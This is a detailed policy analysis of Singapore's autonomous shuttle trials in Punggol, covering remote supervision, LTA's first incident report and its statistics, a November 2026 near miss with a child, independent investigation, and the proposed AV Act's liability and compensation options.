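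Remote staff can work where workers are easier to find, take proper breaks and hand over a vehicle without driving back to a depot. Another advantage is that they cannot grab the wheel during a harmless lane change. If each of them supervised more than one shuttle, the shuttles would start to save labour.

When the supervisor is no longer on board, the largest loss is having someone who can brake when the ADS misjudges a pedestrian. A remote operator can rarely do that. At 40 km/h, the vehicle travels 5.6 metres during a half-second delay in the video and return signal, before the operator has reacted. An operator watching ten vehicles will probably be looking at another one when a pedestrian steps out. LTA's chief technology officer has spoken of "constant remote monitoring", but this saves no staff if each operator watches one vehicle, and an operator with ten screens cannot usefully watch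 every vehicle constantly. Either way, the ADS has to handle the emergency by itself, and the remote operator's job in practice is to help a vehicle that has already stopped.

The connection can also fail. A shuttle that loses it has to stop safely on its own, and a fault in the mobile network could strand a whole fleet at once on a town's main roads. An attacker who got into the control room might gain access to many vehicles from one place. Sun (2026), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Sun Xueling*, said the government is working on a cybersecurity framework for AVs that will cover remote operations.

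Without a supervisor on board, there is also nobody to help an elderly passenger who has fallen, calm a frightened child, or get people out if the battery starts to smoke. After a crash, the first person to reach an injured cyclist would be a passer-by.

Before removing the operator, LTA relies on the Deployment Readiness Assessment, which includes the distance driven without a needed intervention. Siow did not tell Parliament what distance is enough. The figure matters because even if Grab's shuttles had needed no intervention in their 123,000 km, the true rate could still be as high as one every 41,000 km, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty shuttles each driving 30,000 km a year could then need up to 37 interventions a year with nobody on board to make them. Many of these cases would end harmlessly, since not every missed intervention leads to a crash, but others could injure people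 in a town with many schoolchildren.

The useful evidence about supervisors in the control room is how quickly they respond and how often they misunderstand the scene. A count of interventions does not measure their performance.

### Whether an AV has yet run with nobody on board

LTA has approved operation without a safety officer on board once, in July 2025, for WeRide's bus at Resorts World Sentosa. Mothership's *Driverless bus without any safety officer approved by LTA* (2025) reports that the approval followed a year of tests of the bus's remote operations and road performance. The bus has no steering wheel or pedals, and a safety officer had previously ridden along for emergencies. WeRide said the bus had carried tens of thousands of passengers without an incident. Singapore Land Authority's *Geospatial Power! WeRide* (2025) confirms the approval and calls it a first for Southeast Asia.

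The resort is open to the public, but its loop is not much like an ordinary street. No public account appears to describe a passenger AV running on a town road in Singapore without staff on board. It is less clear whether goods vehicles and sweepers, some of which have no seats, always carry staff.

Singapore has very little experience of its own with unsupervised driving. According to Wong, WeRide drove 3,500 km in the first nine months of 2026. Even if the bus covered all of that with no staff on board, it would be less than 2% of the distance the country's AVs drove in that time.

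A much larger test may come in 2028, when Waymo plans to start its service in partnership with the transport ministry and LTA, according to AsiaOne's *Waymo's driverless Jaguar fleet to hit Singapore roads in 2028* (2026). LTA will have to decide how long Waymo's cars should carry a safety operator in Singapore before running without one. By then, it should have several years of takeover records from Punggol to inform that decision.

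## Incident reports and what they show about safety

For most of 2026, people in Singapore learned about the shuttles' mistakes mainly from occasional LTA statements and videos on social media. On 4 December, LTA published its first quarterly report on AVs, which lists seven incidents and no injuries. The country's AVs have driven so little that even a fairly dangerous fleet would probably have injured nobody yet, so the incidents deserve more attention than the lack of injuries.

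### The near miss at Punggol Field Walk

On the morning of 5 November 2026, a Grab shuttle was testing a new route for the on-demand service. It came to a junction in Punggol Field Walk where a woman and a girl were standing at a pedestrian crossing. Chen reports LTA's preliminary account and describes the video, which together give this sequence:

1. The shuttle detected both pedestrians and tracked them continuously. They stood still for some time.
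2. The traffic light turned green and the shuttle began to turn left. The pedestrians' light was also green.
3. The girl stepped off the kerb, on the shuttle's left. The shuttle braked and steered to the right, away from her.
4. The safety operator took over, kept braking and steered further away.
5. The girl stopped, and the shuttle drove past in front of her. The woman pulled her back.

The video appeared on Facebook that night and had more than 260,000 views within two days. AsiaOne reported that the shuttle had failed to give way, which is fair because a turning vehicle has to give way to people crossing on a green light, and this one crossed the girl's path.

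The shuttle was tracking the girl, so the mistake probably lay in predicting what she would do, or in how much risk the developer had set the shuttle to accept, rather than in sensing. LTA pointed out that the pedestrians had been stationary for some time, but people waiting at a red light can be expected to walk once it turns green. Software that predicts a pedestrian's next step mainly from her last few seconds of movement will tend to go wrong just as the lights change. LTA has not said whether the shuttle's software made this error.

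Braking harder once a child steps out would not solve the problem. Suppose a shuttle turns at 15 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels about 3.5 metres before stopping and takes 1.2 seconds, in which time a child can walk 1.7 metres. If she starts closer to its path than that, she may reach it before the shuttle has stopped. At 5 km/h the shuttle stops in less than a metre. A safer shuttle would therefore creep round the corner, or wait, whenever somebody is standing at a crossing with a green light. This would sometimes hold up traffic for people who are only chatting at the kerb, but the delay is worth accepting in a town with so many children.

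LTA told Grab to pause testing "at such junctions" until it had finished investigating, and said it would review whether the shuttle's response should change. The order was proportionate because the same software might make the same mistake at any junction where turning vehicles and pedestrians get a green light together, not only at the one in the video.

LTA also reminded pedestrians to wait until oncoming traffic has completely stopped before they cross. This is good advice near any vehicle, but it does not fit well with Sun's early assurance to residents that they could cross the road as they normally do. Young children are also the least likely to follow it. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Road Traffic Situation 2026* (2026) reports that the traffic police already run road safety outreach for them. The shuttle still has to be safe around children who forget what they were taught.

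By 9 November the press was reporting two near misses. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) found that parents of young children were particularly worried, but that residents were open to the trials continuing. That position was reasonable, and LTA's partial pause was consistent with it, since the pause neither ended the trials nor left them unchanged.

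### The first Pulse Report

The first *Autonomous Vehicle Pulse Report* covers January to September 2026 and also includes incidents up to 3 December. Wong reports that the next one is due by February 2027.

| | January to September 2026 | Third quarter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven by all AVs | 189,300 km | 98,700 km |
| Passenger rides | 35,600 | 23,000 |
| Injuries or deaths | None | None |
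| Incidents listed | List starts in July | 3 |

LTA has approved 30 vehicles, of which 24 carry passengers and six deliver goods or clean roads. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the six delivery and cleaning vehicles drove about 5,700 km without an incident, so all seven incidents involved passenger vehicles. Three happened in the third quarter and four between 1 October and 3 December.

LTA found that the AV was not at fault in two of the seven incidents. Xinhua reports that LTA is reviewing the vehicles' performance in the other five with the operators, who will have to make corrections and improve their systems. LTA may also suspend testing where an incident happened. CNA reports that the authorities considered two of the incidents breaches of traffic rules.

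Lianhe Zaobao reported in the headline of a second article that day that all four incidents from the fourth quarter were still under investigation. If so, the two incidents in which LTA cleared the AV must both date from the third quarter, which leaves only one other incident from that quarter. At least one of the two breaches must then have occurred in an incident that LTA is still investigating, unless another road user broke the rules. The near miss at Punggol Field Walk would fit, since it involved a failure to give way.

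A finding that the AV was not at fault establishes who broke the rules, but is weaker evidence of how well the AV drove. Suppose a shuttle brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it. The driver behind will usually be blamed for following too closely, but a better automated driving system would have ignored the bag. Careful human drivers also avoid many accidents that would have been somebody else's fault. LTA is therefore right to keep these cases on its list, and should keep counting them when it measures trends.

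### "Accident-free", with seven incidents

The headline of Wong's article says AVs completed 35,600 rides "accident-free" in nine months, while CNA's headline on the same report mentions seven incidents. The headlines differ partly because four of the seven incidents happened after September, outside the nine-month period.

The other three fall inside them, as does the January collision at Edgedale Plains, in which a ComfortDelGro shuttle hit a road divider and damaged its bumper. Most people would call that an accident. The headline is accurate only if "accident" means one that hurts somebody, or if it refers only to trips with passengers, since the shuttle was carrying none. Xinhua reports LTA's own narrower and clearer statement that no road traffic incident involving an AV has caused injury or death.

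What counts as an incident also varies. The 2017 Rules require operators to report malfunctions of the autonomous system and accidents that cause injury or damage. LTA's list starts only in July, but it seems broader in one respect, because it presumably includes the near miss at Punggol Field Walk, where nothing was damaged and the sensors appear to have worked.

| Event | Did it hurt anyone? | Must the operator report it under the 2017 Rules? | Is it on LTA's list? |
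|---|---|---|---|
| A shuttle knocks down a cyclist (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | It would be |
| Collision with the divider, January 2026 | No | Yes | No, the list starts in July |
| Near miss at Punggol Field Walk, November 2026 | No | Only if the system malfunctioned, or if LTA made it a condition | Presumably |
| A safety operator brakes just in time and nobody films it (hypothetical) | No | Only if the system malfunctioned, or if LTA made it a condition | Uncertain |

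The last row matters most for judging the technology because it probably describes the most common kind of serious mistake when a safety operator is on board.

TRL's *Road Incident Taxonomy*, a British report on the same problem, describes ways to capture and categorise safety events involving low-speed automated vehicles (AVs). It warns that AVs may cause new types of collision, and that even if they are safer overall, the public may distrust them if their accidents are "particularly unpalatable". Categories designed around human crashes could miss these new types. They could also miss events with no collision, such as an AV delaying an ambulance by stopping in front of it.

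Comparing one quarter with the next also requires a fixed definition of an incident. After a video with 250,000 views, residents will probably film more shuttles and operators may report more cautiously. If LTA then lists twice as many incidents, the driving may have become worse, or people may be noticing more incidents. LTA could distinguish between these explanations by sorting incidents into injuries, damage, breaches without contact and near misses, and by stating how it learned of each one.

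### Whether incidents are becoming more frequent

Three incidents happened in the 92 days of the third quarter, and four happened in 64 days of the fourth. If the fleet kept driving the same distance each day, it covered about 68,700 km in those 64 days, and the rate rose from one incident per 32,900 km to one per 17,200 km.

Seven incidents are too few to show whether the rate has doubled or stayed the same. If the true rate never changed and the incidents fell at random across the 156 days, at least four would fall in the last 64 days about 31% of the time. LTA has not yet published the distance for the fourth quarter, and a larger distance would make the apparent rise smaller.

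Even the third quarter's rate is only a rough estimate. With three incidents in 98,700 km, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one incident per 160,000 km to one per 11,000 km. At this stage, any difference between Grab's rate and ComfortDelGro's would mostly be due to chance.

### How much 189,300 kilometres can show

The absence of injuries also needs some arithmetic. Let *r* be the true rate of injury accidents per kilometre, and suppose they happen independently. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

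e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

The fleet drove 189,300 km in nine months without an injury accident. The statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its injury accident rate at about one per 63,000 km. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without injuring anyone. The true rate may be far lower, but the fleet did not drive far enough to show it.

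The same formula puts the plausible risk of an injury accident at no more than about 1 in 12,000 per ride, based on 35,600 rides with no injuries. Someone who rode to and from work 250 days a year would take 24 years to make 12,000 trips. This is moderately reassuring for an individual passenger, but much less so for a town where thousands of people might ride every day.

To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one per million kilometres, the fleet would need to drive 3 million km without an injury. At the third-quarter pace of 98,700 km, that would take about seven and a half years. One injury along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million km, because the bound for a single accident is roughly 4.7/*n*.

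A larger fleet would reach 3 million km sooner. The vehicles drove further in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. If Singapore had 150 vehicles, the most that Siow had hoped for by the end of 2026, and each drove as far as the present ones do, the fleet would reach that distance in about six quarters. But deaths are so rare that no realistic fleet in Singapore could show a low death rate by distance alone. Showing at most one death per 100 million km would require 300 million km of driving, which would take about 760 years at the third-quarter pace and 150 years with the larger fleet.

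These calculations also rest on assumptions that favour the technology. They treat all AVs as equally safe, although Grab and ComfortDelGro use software from different developers. ComfortDelGro's 54,500 km alone supports a bound of only one injury accident per 18,000 km. The calculations also ignore software updates, which can make older kilometres a poor guide to how the current version drives. The passenger shuttles in Punggol had a safety operator on board throughout, so their record reflects the vehicle and operator together, and a vehicle without an operator could be much less safe.

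### Comparison with human drivers

Judging whether human drivers would have done better requires an accident rate for them. *Singapore's mid-year traffic situation* (Yeam, 2026) reports that Singapore had more than 3,900 road accidents that caused casualties in the first half of 2026, nearly 3% more than a year earlier. Calculating a rate also requires the distance that people drove, so the rate that follows is a rough estimate, not an official one.

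Singapore has about a million motor vehicles. If they average 16,000 km a year each, together they would drive 8 billion km in six months, or about 2 million km for every accident with casualties. If a typical accident involves two vehicles, a vehicle is in about one such accident for every million kilometres it drives.

At that rate, human drivers covering the same 189,300 km would have 0.19 accidents with casualties on average, and an 83% chance of having none. Drivers five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance of having none. The AVs' clean record is therefore likely if they are as safe as human drivers, and unsurprising if they are several times more dangerous. It rules out only an extremely dangerous fleet, since the bound of one per 63,000 km is about 16 times the estimated human rate.

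The comparison is also weak because the national count includes motorcycles and expressways, while the shuttles mostly drive on town streets in daylight. A fair benchmark would be the record of ordinary buses and private-hire cars on the same roads in Punggol at the same hours. LTA and the police probably have most of the data needed to calculate it.

None of this suggests that the shuttles are unsafe. Injuries are too few for LTA to learn what it needs from them, and it should not want more. It needs data on harmless events that happen often enough to count.

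### What passengers can judge

LTA also surveyed 2,330 riders in the third quarter. Lianhe Zaobao reports that 98% felt safe and 98% would recommend the service, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. These results presumably include responses from LTA's smaller July survey.

The survey is good evidence that passengers like the service but weak evidence of its safety, partly because of who answered. People who distrust AVs are unlikely to board one, so the survey leaves out the most worried residents. All the answers also predate the November near misses. The girl at Punggol Field Walk and the woman with her would not have been in the sample, because they were not passengers.

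LTA could survey people who live or walk near the routes about their experiences with the shuttles. "Has a shuttle ever failed to give way to you at a crossing?" would produce more useful answers than "Do you feel safe?", because news coverage affects how safe people feel. The survey would also pick up some near misses that nobody filmed, though people would misremember a few and might blame a shuttle for ordinary caution.

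### Takeovers and unfilmed near misses

The Pulse Report does not appear to include the number of times safety operators took control. But The Edge Singapore reports that ComfortDelGro measures manual interventions per kilometre, and LTA needs a count to apply the distance requirement that Siow described to Parliament. In June, The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro serves over 1,500 riders in Punggol autonomous vehicle trial* reported that the company's system was "faring well on roads". Quarterly takeover rates would let outsiders check this and see whether the system was improving.

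The takeover rate should cover only necessary takeovers, since cautious operators would inflate a count of all takeovers. LTA should also give the reasons for the necessary ones, because one to avoid a pedestrian deserves more attention than twenty to get round parked lorries.

Near misses should be measured in a way that does not depend on passers-by filming them. Traffic engineers often use the gap in time between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. For example, if a child reaches a spot on a crossing 0.8 seconds after a shuttle's rear bumper clears it, the gap is 0.8 seconds. LTA could count every gap below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds. Software could search for these gaps in the recordings that operators already have to keep, including any that the passengers and the safety operator did not notice.

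The threshold would catch some harmless events, such as a man deliberately stepping out just behind a passing shuttle, so staff would have to review a sample. If close gaps with pedestrians happened once every 10,000 km, the fleet would have recorded about 19 in nine months, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly 11 and 30 over the same distance. The incidents on LTA's list do not allow nearly as precise an estimate. It is less certain how well close gaps predict injuries, and LTA would have to test that against crash data from larger fleets abroad.

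Britain is considering a similar step. TaxiPoint's *Government weighs-up publication of autonomous vehicle ‘near miss’ incident data* reports that the Department for Transport is deciding whether to publish incident and near-miss data from AV trials. The transport minister Lord Hendy said a standard reporting framework already covers incidents in trials with a safety driver.

Publishing the raw data would be harder to justify, because videos show the faces of passengers and passers-by, and sensor recordings can reveal how a developer's system works. As a reasonable compromise, LTA could publish a short account of each incident, with a diagram, speeds and timings, and let university researchers study the full recordings under a confidentiality agreement. From such an account of the Punggol Field Walk incident, the public would learn the shuttle's speed as the girl stepped out, when it began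 to brake and how close it came to her.

### Who investigates

LTA helps firms develop AVs, authorises their vehicles and investigates incidents alongside the Traffic Police and the fleet operators. Each role is legitimate, but combining them creates a conflict of interest. LTA might have to conclude, for example, that it had approved a bad plan for takeovers or emergencies.

The Edgedale Plains collision shows why independent review matters. The Land Transport Authority and ComfortDelGro reviewed it jointly, cleared the software and traced the collision to the safety operator's intervention. That conclusion may be correct, but it favoured the company's software supplier and the agency that had approved the trial over the safety operator. Nobody outside the review published a check of the simulation.

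There is also a good case for LTA. Its staff already know the vehicles, which a separate investigator would need time to learn, and it can demand live data and stop a shuttle the same day. A serious injury would damage its AV programme far more than an embarrassing report, so it has a strong interest in finding faults early. It has also published awkward findings, including two breaches of traffic rules by vehicles or people involved in the incidents it listed. An agency trying to hide problems would not have started a quarterly report. LTA deserves credit for starting one, which it intends to give the public an "informed, evidence-based and data-driven understanding" of how AVs perform.

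According to Lianhe Zaobao's headline of 11 November, LTA was reviewing the near misses with the operators and would suspend or revoke permission to operate if necessary. It has the legal power to do this at once. But the promise does not answer the objection about independence, because LTA itself would decide when suspension was necessary. The promise would be more credible if LTA stated in advance what would lead to a suspension. For instance, it could say that if an AV injures somebody while breaking a traffic rule, every vehicle with the same software will stop carrying passengers until LTA has approved a fix.

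Singapore already uses separate investigators for other kinds of transport. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, part of the transport ministry, investigates air, sea and rail accidents to prevent future ones, and leaves licensing to the regulators. It could take over AV cases that involve an injury, and perhaps a few of the worst near misses, while LTA kept the power to stop vehicles immediately. The separation would be incomplete because the bureau and LTA answer to the same minister, but the people who gave an approval would not also judge whether it had been a mistake.

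## The proposed AV Act: accountability, liability and compensation

Under Singapore law, if a driverless shuttle injures someone, fault largely determines who compensates them and whether anyone committed an offence. In May 2026 the Ministry of Transport (MOT) consulted the public on changing this in the permanent AV Act. AVs have not yet injured anyone on Singapore's roads, according to CNA, so the courts have probably never decided an AV injury claim.

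### Fault when nobody is driving

Singapore has no liability law specific to AVs, so the ordinary law of negligence applies, as HSF Kramer explains. An injured person has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. This is usually simple when a human was driving. If a driver hits a cyclist while looking at a phone, the driver was careless and their insurer pays.

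Software cannot be negligent in law because it is not a person. An injured cyclist therefore has to find a person or company that was negligent, such as the safety operator, the company running the fleet, the developer or the maker of a sensor. Each of these can blame the others, and they hold most of the evidence.

The cyclist's position is worse if all of them were careful. A developer might test its software thoroughly and follow every standard, and the software might still misjudge one cyclist in ten million. A human driver who made the same mistake would probably be liable, because a court would ask what a reasonable driver would have done at that moment. It would judge the developer by what a reasonable developer would have done over years of work. The developer might meet that standard, in which case it would owe the cyclist nothing.

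This problem is easy to exaggerate, because courts can infer carelessness when an accident would not normally happen without it. Most collisions are also of familiar kinds. For example, a vehicle that turns across a cyclist's path is normally in the wrong, whether a person or a computer was steering it. The lawyers at the Singapore Academy of Law's roundtable in May 2026 thought the existing law generally adequate, according to the Academy's written response (2026), which reports the participants' views and not the Academy's own position.

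### Claims and charges under the sandbox

AVs in the sandbox come under the same fault-based motor insurance as other vehicles. Rajah & Tann's *MOT Consults on Proposed Legislative Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the consultation, names the two guides that insurers follow when they pay claims. The State Courts' Motor Accident Guide suggests how to divide fault in common types of collision, and insurers use the Barometer of Liability Agreement in a similar way among themselves. A cyclist who was 25% to blame would normally receive a quarter less compensation.

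Operators have to carry liability insurance, which pays only what the insured party legally owes. It protects victims if the company cannot pay, but not if they cannot prove that the company was at fault. When cover fails, victims can turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by all motor insurers in Singapore, though the roundtable heard that claiming through it can be cumbersome.

Criminal liability is separate. The police can charge a safety operator with an ordinary driving offence, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The police can also charge the company under the 2017 Rules if its system was not functioning properly, even if the company took reasonable care. But the fine is at most S$5,000 and goes to the state. A conviction might help a cyclist's claim, but it would not by itself give the cyclist a right to compensation.

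### Why insurers hesitate

Allianz agreed to insure WeRide's Sentosa bus, which runs without staff on board. Insurance Business' *Allianz backs Singapore's first fully driverless bus* reports that Ong Biying, the insurer's chief operating officer, cited LTA's strict safety framework and the bus's accident-free record. That record comes from a 1.2-kilometre loop, so it would help little in pricing a policy for a town shuttle.

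Other insurers have been slower. Cecilia Siah of Income Insurance said AVs shift liability towards manufacturers and software developers and make fault harder to determine. Singlife, another local insurer, is waiting to see how the risks develop, according to Broadsheet Asia's *Singapore’s Driverless Bus Insurance*. MooVita, which builds AVs in Singapore, hopes premiums will fall to the level of those for conventional vehicles as safety data accumulates.

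Insurance is hard to price because the AVs have driven so little. Their injury accident rate could be anything up to about one per 63,000 km, compared with roughly one per million km for human drivers. If a shuttle drives 16,000 km a year and an average injury claim costs S$40,000, the insurer should expect to pay about S$640 a year at the human rate and about S$10,000 at the highest rate consistent with the data. A cautious insurer will base its premium on something near the higher figure or refuse to insure the shuttle.

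Insurers also face legal uncertainty. In June 2026, Asia Insurance Review's *AVs in Singapore face an underwriting conundrum* described a market still waiting for clarity on liability. The Act could settle who pays claims, but insurers will still need more driving data to estimate how often claims will arise.

### Two tiers and four actors

Siow told Parliament in February 2026 that the government was reviewing liability with insurers and lawyers. The consultation ran from 4 May to 30 June. The Ministry of Transport said the Act should give legal clarity to businesses and assurance to commuters.

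MOT proposes two tiers. In the first, companies would test AVs under authorisation, usually with a safety operator on board. In the second, they would run commercial services under licences, which the government could suspend or revoke. The government would also approve the vehicles. Under type approval, an authority examines a model once, and the manufacturer can then sell identical copies without a full examination of each.

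The ministry divides responsibility among four actors. Hamzah (2026), in *AVs on Singapore roads*, describes their duties in commercial service:

| Actor | Main duty | How the government would enforce it | Likely example in Punggol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity in charge of AV technology | Supply a safe system and show technical competence | A licence, with local corporate requirements | WeRide or Pony.ai |
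| Fleet operator | Run and maintain the vehicles, and keep the software up to date | A licence | Grab or ComfortDelGro |
| Safety operator | Intervene when necessary | Perhaps a vocational licence or certificate | Staff on board |
| Remote operator | Respond to the system's alerts by following set procedures | Perhaps a vocational licence or certificate | Staff in a control room |

The proposal in the first row would fill a gap in the 2017 Rules, which place no duty on the firm that wrote the software. LTA could order the developer to fix a fault without going through its customer. The local corporate requirements would presumably also give a court a company in Singapore to deal with.

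Some lawyers at the roundtable thought the separate licence was unnecessary. A fleet operator chooses its technology and can control maintenance by contract, so the government could license the operator alone. They pointed to Singapore's rules for critical computer systems and telecommunications, which usually bind the operator and not its suppliers. They thought a separate licence would make more sense if individuals bought their own AVs, because no company would then be managing the vehicles as a fleet.

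The gap in knowledge between the two firms weakens this objection. A fleet operator can require its supplier to provide safe software, but it may not be able to tell whether the software is safe. If two fleet operators bought the same system, LTA would also do better to deal with a fault once, with the developer. Under the lawyers' proposal, though, nobody could escape responsibility by arguing over which licence covered a failure. Parliament could get both benefits by licensing the developer and still making the fleet operator answerable to the public.

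### From individual to corporate responsibility

MOT wants responsibility to move from individuals to companies as vehicles become fully driverless, because drivers and supervisors will have less control over them. A remote operator who helps a shuttle deal with a parked lorry cannot reasonably be held responsible for how it brakes at the next crossing. Companies can improve the software and training and put more staff on duty, and the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to do so.

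During testing, though, the safety operator would keep a large share of the legal risk. If the system prompts the operator to take over and the operator's action or inaction causes an accident, the operator would face the existing traffic offences. Inaction includes failing to take manual control within a reasonable time.

A reasonable time to respond is hard to define. At 40 km/h, a shuttle covers about 30 metres in the time an average person needs to take over from automation. If the prompt comes when a cyclist is 20 metres ahead, even a quick operator may be unable to prevent the crash. The Act should therefore make the company show that the prompt came early enough before anyone prosecutes the operator for responding too late.

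The most dangerous errors may produce no prompt. An operator who then notices a cyclist late could still be charged with careless driving under the present law. The law also needs to address crashes that follow an operator's intervention. At Edgedale Plains in January 2026, the shuttle detected an object that was not on the road and was changing lanes as a precaution when the operator took over and it hit a divider. Fear of prosecution will lead some operators to wait too long and others to take over needlessly, depending on which they think is more likely to be prosecuted. A sensible rule would protect operators who followed their training in good faith and leave the company responsible for bad training.

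Grab's shuttles were due to start charging fares with a safety operator still on board. If charging fares marks the start of commercial service and so moves the shuttles to another tier, the operator's legal position could change that day, even though the job and the software stay the same. It would be better to tie the change to how much control the operator still has.

### An offence of providing a defective AV

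The ministry's proposed offences include "provision of defective AV (incl. software)", for which the technology firm would be liable. The argument for this offence is that a developer that knows its software misses cyclists at dusk should not be able to treat injuries as a business cost. A conviction could damage a firm everywhere it operates, whereas losing a licence in Singapore might matter little to a firm with much larger markets elsewhere.

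One lawyer objected that almost all software is defective at some time. The response by the Singapore Academy of Law adds that investigators can often trace a crash to the technology in general, but usually find it very hard to establish that defective software was the exact cause. If a shuttle braked late, the cause might be a dirty lens, a poor map, a slow processor or a bad prediction, and often a combination of these. Prosecutors would have to exclude the innocent explanations beyond reasonable doubt.

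A broad offence could therefore seem severe but be nearly useless in court. Prosecutors would find it easier to prove that a company hid a known danger from LTA, gave it false test results, or kept vehicles running after an order to stop. The evidence would be in emails and logs, so a court would not need to understand a neural network. The roundtable's suggestion to punish long delays in fixing a serious known defect also fits this approach.

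### Presumptions and safe harbours

The consultation also raises a statutory presumption to help victims "overcome evidential difficulties", which would reverse the burden of proof. If the law presumed that an AV was defective after certain crashes, the cyclist would not have to prove a fault in the code, and the company would lose unless it proved there was none. This is partly fair because the company has the code, the test results and the recording, but it could make a careful company pay for a crash that nobody can explain.

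Most of the roundtable's personal injury and insurance lawyers thought a presumption unnecessary because they preferred a system in which a victim would only have to show that the AV caused the injury, not that its software was defective. If the government does not adopt such a system and the cyclist still has to prove fault, a presumption could decide the case. It might also be useful between the companies, because an insurer that has paid the cyclist will find it just as hard to prove a defect.

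A safe harbour, by contrast, protects a company from liability if it met a set standard. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, and might be more willing to enter a small market. The same lawyers opposed safe harbours for civil claims because these would weaken protection for victims, but accepted that limited ones might suit criminal liability in some circumstances.

The distinction is a good one because a company that did everything the government asked does not deserve punishment, but an injured cyclist needs money for treatment and lost wages whether or not the software met the standard. A civil safe harbour would make the cyclist pay for an injury caused by a gap in the standard. It would do less harm if it applied only between companies, after the victim had received compensation. Even then, developers might stop improving their software once it met the standard, unless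 LTA revised the standard often.

### One party paying first

Roundtable participants generally supported making a single party responsible at first, so that a victim does not have to work out which of several firms failed. Most of the personal injury and insurance lawyers favoured the fleet operator. After its insurer had paid, the operator, the developer and the suppliers could argue over the cost among themselves. Not all of the data and cybersecurity lawyers agreed that the operator should be responsible first by default.

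The arrangement is defensible even though Grab would pay for mistakes in code that WeRide wrote. Unlike a cyclist, Grab chose the code, earns money from the service, and can demand an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover such losses. The arrangement does favour large operators, since a small company may lack the bargaining power to get an indemnity, and without one its premiums will rise.

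### Three ways to compensate victims

The consultation paper sets out three options for how AV insurance would pay. Rajah & Tann describes the mechanism and main weakness of each.

Option A keeps the present system but requires the insurer to pay within a prescribed time if nobody disputes the claim. It is the smallest change and would stop insurers delaying simple claims. Disputed claims could still lead to long court proceedings. Option A would therefore help least in crashes with an unclear cause, which are the hardest for the law to handle and the ones where victims most need help.

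Under Option B, the AV's insurer pays in full if the AV caused the accident, then recovers money from others who were at fault. The ministry worries that insurers may find recovery difficult and raise premiums. For example, a foreign supplier might have few assets in Singapore, or a contract might limit what the supplier owes.

Option C is a no-fault system in which AV insurers always pay and do not recover the money from anyone. Victims would get the most certainty, but MOT sees a high risk of moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears the cost. Premiums might become exorbitant, or insurers might refuse to cover AVs.

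Moral hazard could affect both sides of a collision. Hamzah reports the ministry's concern that AV operators might take less care, and that other drivers might choose to collide with an AV rather than an ordinary vehicle because the payout would be easier to get. The lawyers also feared fraud and unsustainable costs. These fears are more convincing for vehicle damage than for serious injuries, which few people would risk for money. People do exaggerate minor injuries, though. A no-fault scheme that paid only for medical treatment and lost wages, up to a limit, would avoid much of the problem but leave seriously injured people to sue for the rest.

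MOT acknowledged that more generous treatment of victims could be justified while the technology is new and the government is trying to build public confidence. Another reason is that people on the street did not choose to take part in the trials. But a pedestrian hit by an ordinary taxi needs compensation just as much, and may wonder why the law treats them worse.

The roundtable's personal injury and insurance lawyers preferred Option B, and they were probably right. But the option needs a clear definition of "caused". If a cyclist swerves into the side of a shuttle driving straight ahead, the accident would not have happened without the shuttle, yet few people would say the shuttle caused it. Courts often resolve such cases by asking who did something wrong, which would bring the dispute about fault back into the first stage. Parliament could limit this by setting a deadline for payment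 in common situations, such as a turning AV hitting somebody going straight on.

Britain has a law similar to Option B. The transport minister, Lord Hendy (2025), explains in a letter that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer directly liable when a vehicle on an official list causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer may owe less if the injured person contributed to the accident.

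### A cyclist's claim under each system

In a hypothetical crash in Punggol, a shuttle in autonomous mode turns left across the path of a cyclist riding straight on. He hits its side and breaks his wrist. His treatment costs, lost wages and compensation for pain total S$80,000. The system does not prompt the safety operator, who brakes too late. The fleet operator blames the prediction software, while the developer says the fleet operator failed to install an update. The cyclist was looking at his phone, and a court would put his share of the blame at 25%.

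Under the present law, the fleet operator reports the crash, and LTA and the Traffic Police investigate. To claim against the fleet operator, the cyclist has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the fleet operator or its safety operator was careless. The shuttle's left turn is strong evidence. If the insurer accepts it, the parties may settle for S$60,000 using the Motor Accident Guide. If the insurer argues that the safety operator could not have reacted in time and that the fleet operator had no reason to doubt the software, the cyclist may need technical experts, the recording and perhaps a separate claim against the developer. The case could take years, and the cyclist receives no compensation if the court finds that nobody was careless.

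The proposed options would change his position as follows:

| System | What the cyclist must prove | Who pays him | When | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | That somebody's carelessness caused the injury | The insurer of whoever is liable | After a settlement or judgment | S$60,000, or nothing if nobody was careless |
| Option A | The same | The same | By a deadline if the claim is undisputed, otherwise as now | The same |
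| Option B | That the AV caused the accident | The AV's insurer | Before the companies settle who was at fault | S$60,000 if his own share of blame still counts |
| Option C | Presumably only that the AV was involved | The AV's insurer | Without waiting for a finding of fault | Presumably S$80,000 |

The dispute over the update would therefore delay his payment under the present law and Option A, but not under Option B. After paying him S$60,000, the insurer might establish that the developer was 70% responsible and the fleet operator 30%. It would then recover S$42,000 from the developer and bear the other S$18,000 on behalf of the fleet operator. If it could not recover from the developer, it would bear the whole sum and probably charge the fleet operator more the next year.

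As for punishment, the police might at present charge the safety operator, although the lack of a prompt and the short time to react would help the defence. If the vehicle were in commercial service under the new Act, the government could act against the fleet operator's licence for the missed update. Prosecutors could charge the developer with providing a defective AV, but they would have to show that the old software was defective.

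### Self-insurance and hacking

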